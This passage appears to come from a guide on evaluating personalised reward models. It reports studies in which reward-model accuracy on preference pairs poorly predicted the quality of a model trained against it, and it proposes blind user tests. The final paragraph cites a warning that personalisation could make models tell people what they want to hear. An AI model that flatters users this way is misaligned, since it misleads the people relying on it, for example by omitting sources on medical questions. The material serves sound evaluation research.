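For a personal dataset, the builder can hold out some of each user's choices between accuracy and formatting as test pairs. If the model has learned from the filtered data that Ines likes tables when she actually wanted correct weights, it will mispredict her choices on these pairs. Where users have explained some of their choices, rationale consistency gives a separate score for the reasons.

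### The responses the model goes on to favour

Developers often use a reward model to choose or train another model's responses, and accuracy on pairs is a weak guide to how well that will go. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. They then had a larger model score how well its answers met each person's listed needs. On questions about art and entertainment, the small model scored 0.123 before training:

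| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 48.5% | 0.299 |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 0.311 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63.2% | 0.007 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 62.1% | 0.063 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 60.9% | 0.061 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 66.6% | 0.043 |

Training with the most accurate reward model made the answers worse, while training with the one whose accuracy was no better than chance more than doubled the score. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, which probably made the failures more extreme. When they used the same reward models only to pick the best of 16 answers, all six improved on the starting score.

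Across all three subject areas, benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results from picking answers and 0.37 with results from training. Ma and colleagues present these correlations as strong predictive power because PersonalRewardBench's were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model with P-GenRM as the reward. Three AI judges, rather than the users themselves, rated how well its responses suited each user. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the 3.16 of a 70B Llama model without this training. They did not train another model with an ordinary reward model for comparison, so the gain may not come from personalisation.

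A better test is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the random subset, then show users a response from each without saying which is which. The builder should also measure how the responses changed in length, formatting, factual errors and agreement with the user. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could make models more likely to tell people what they want to hear. If Ines's persona includes a preference for short answers, the builder should check whether the model still cites sources when answering her medical questions.
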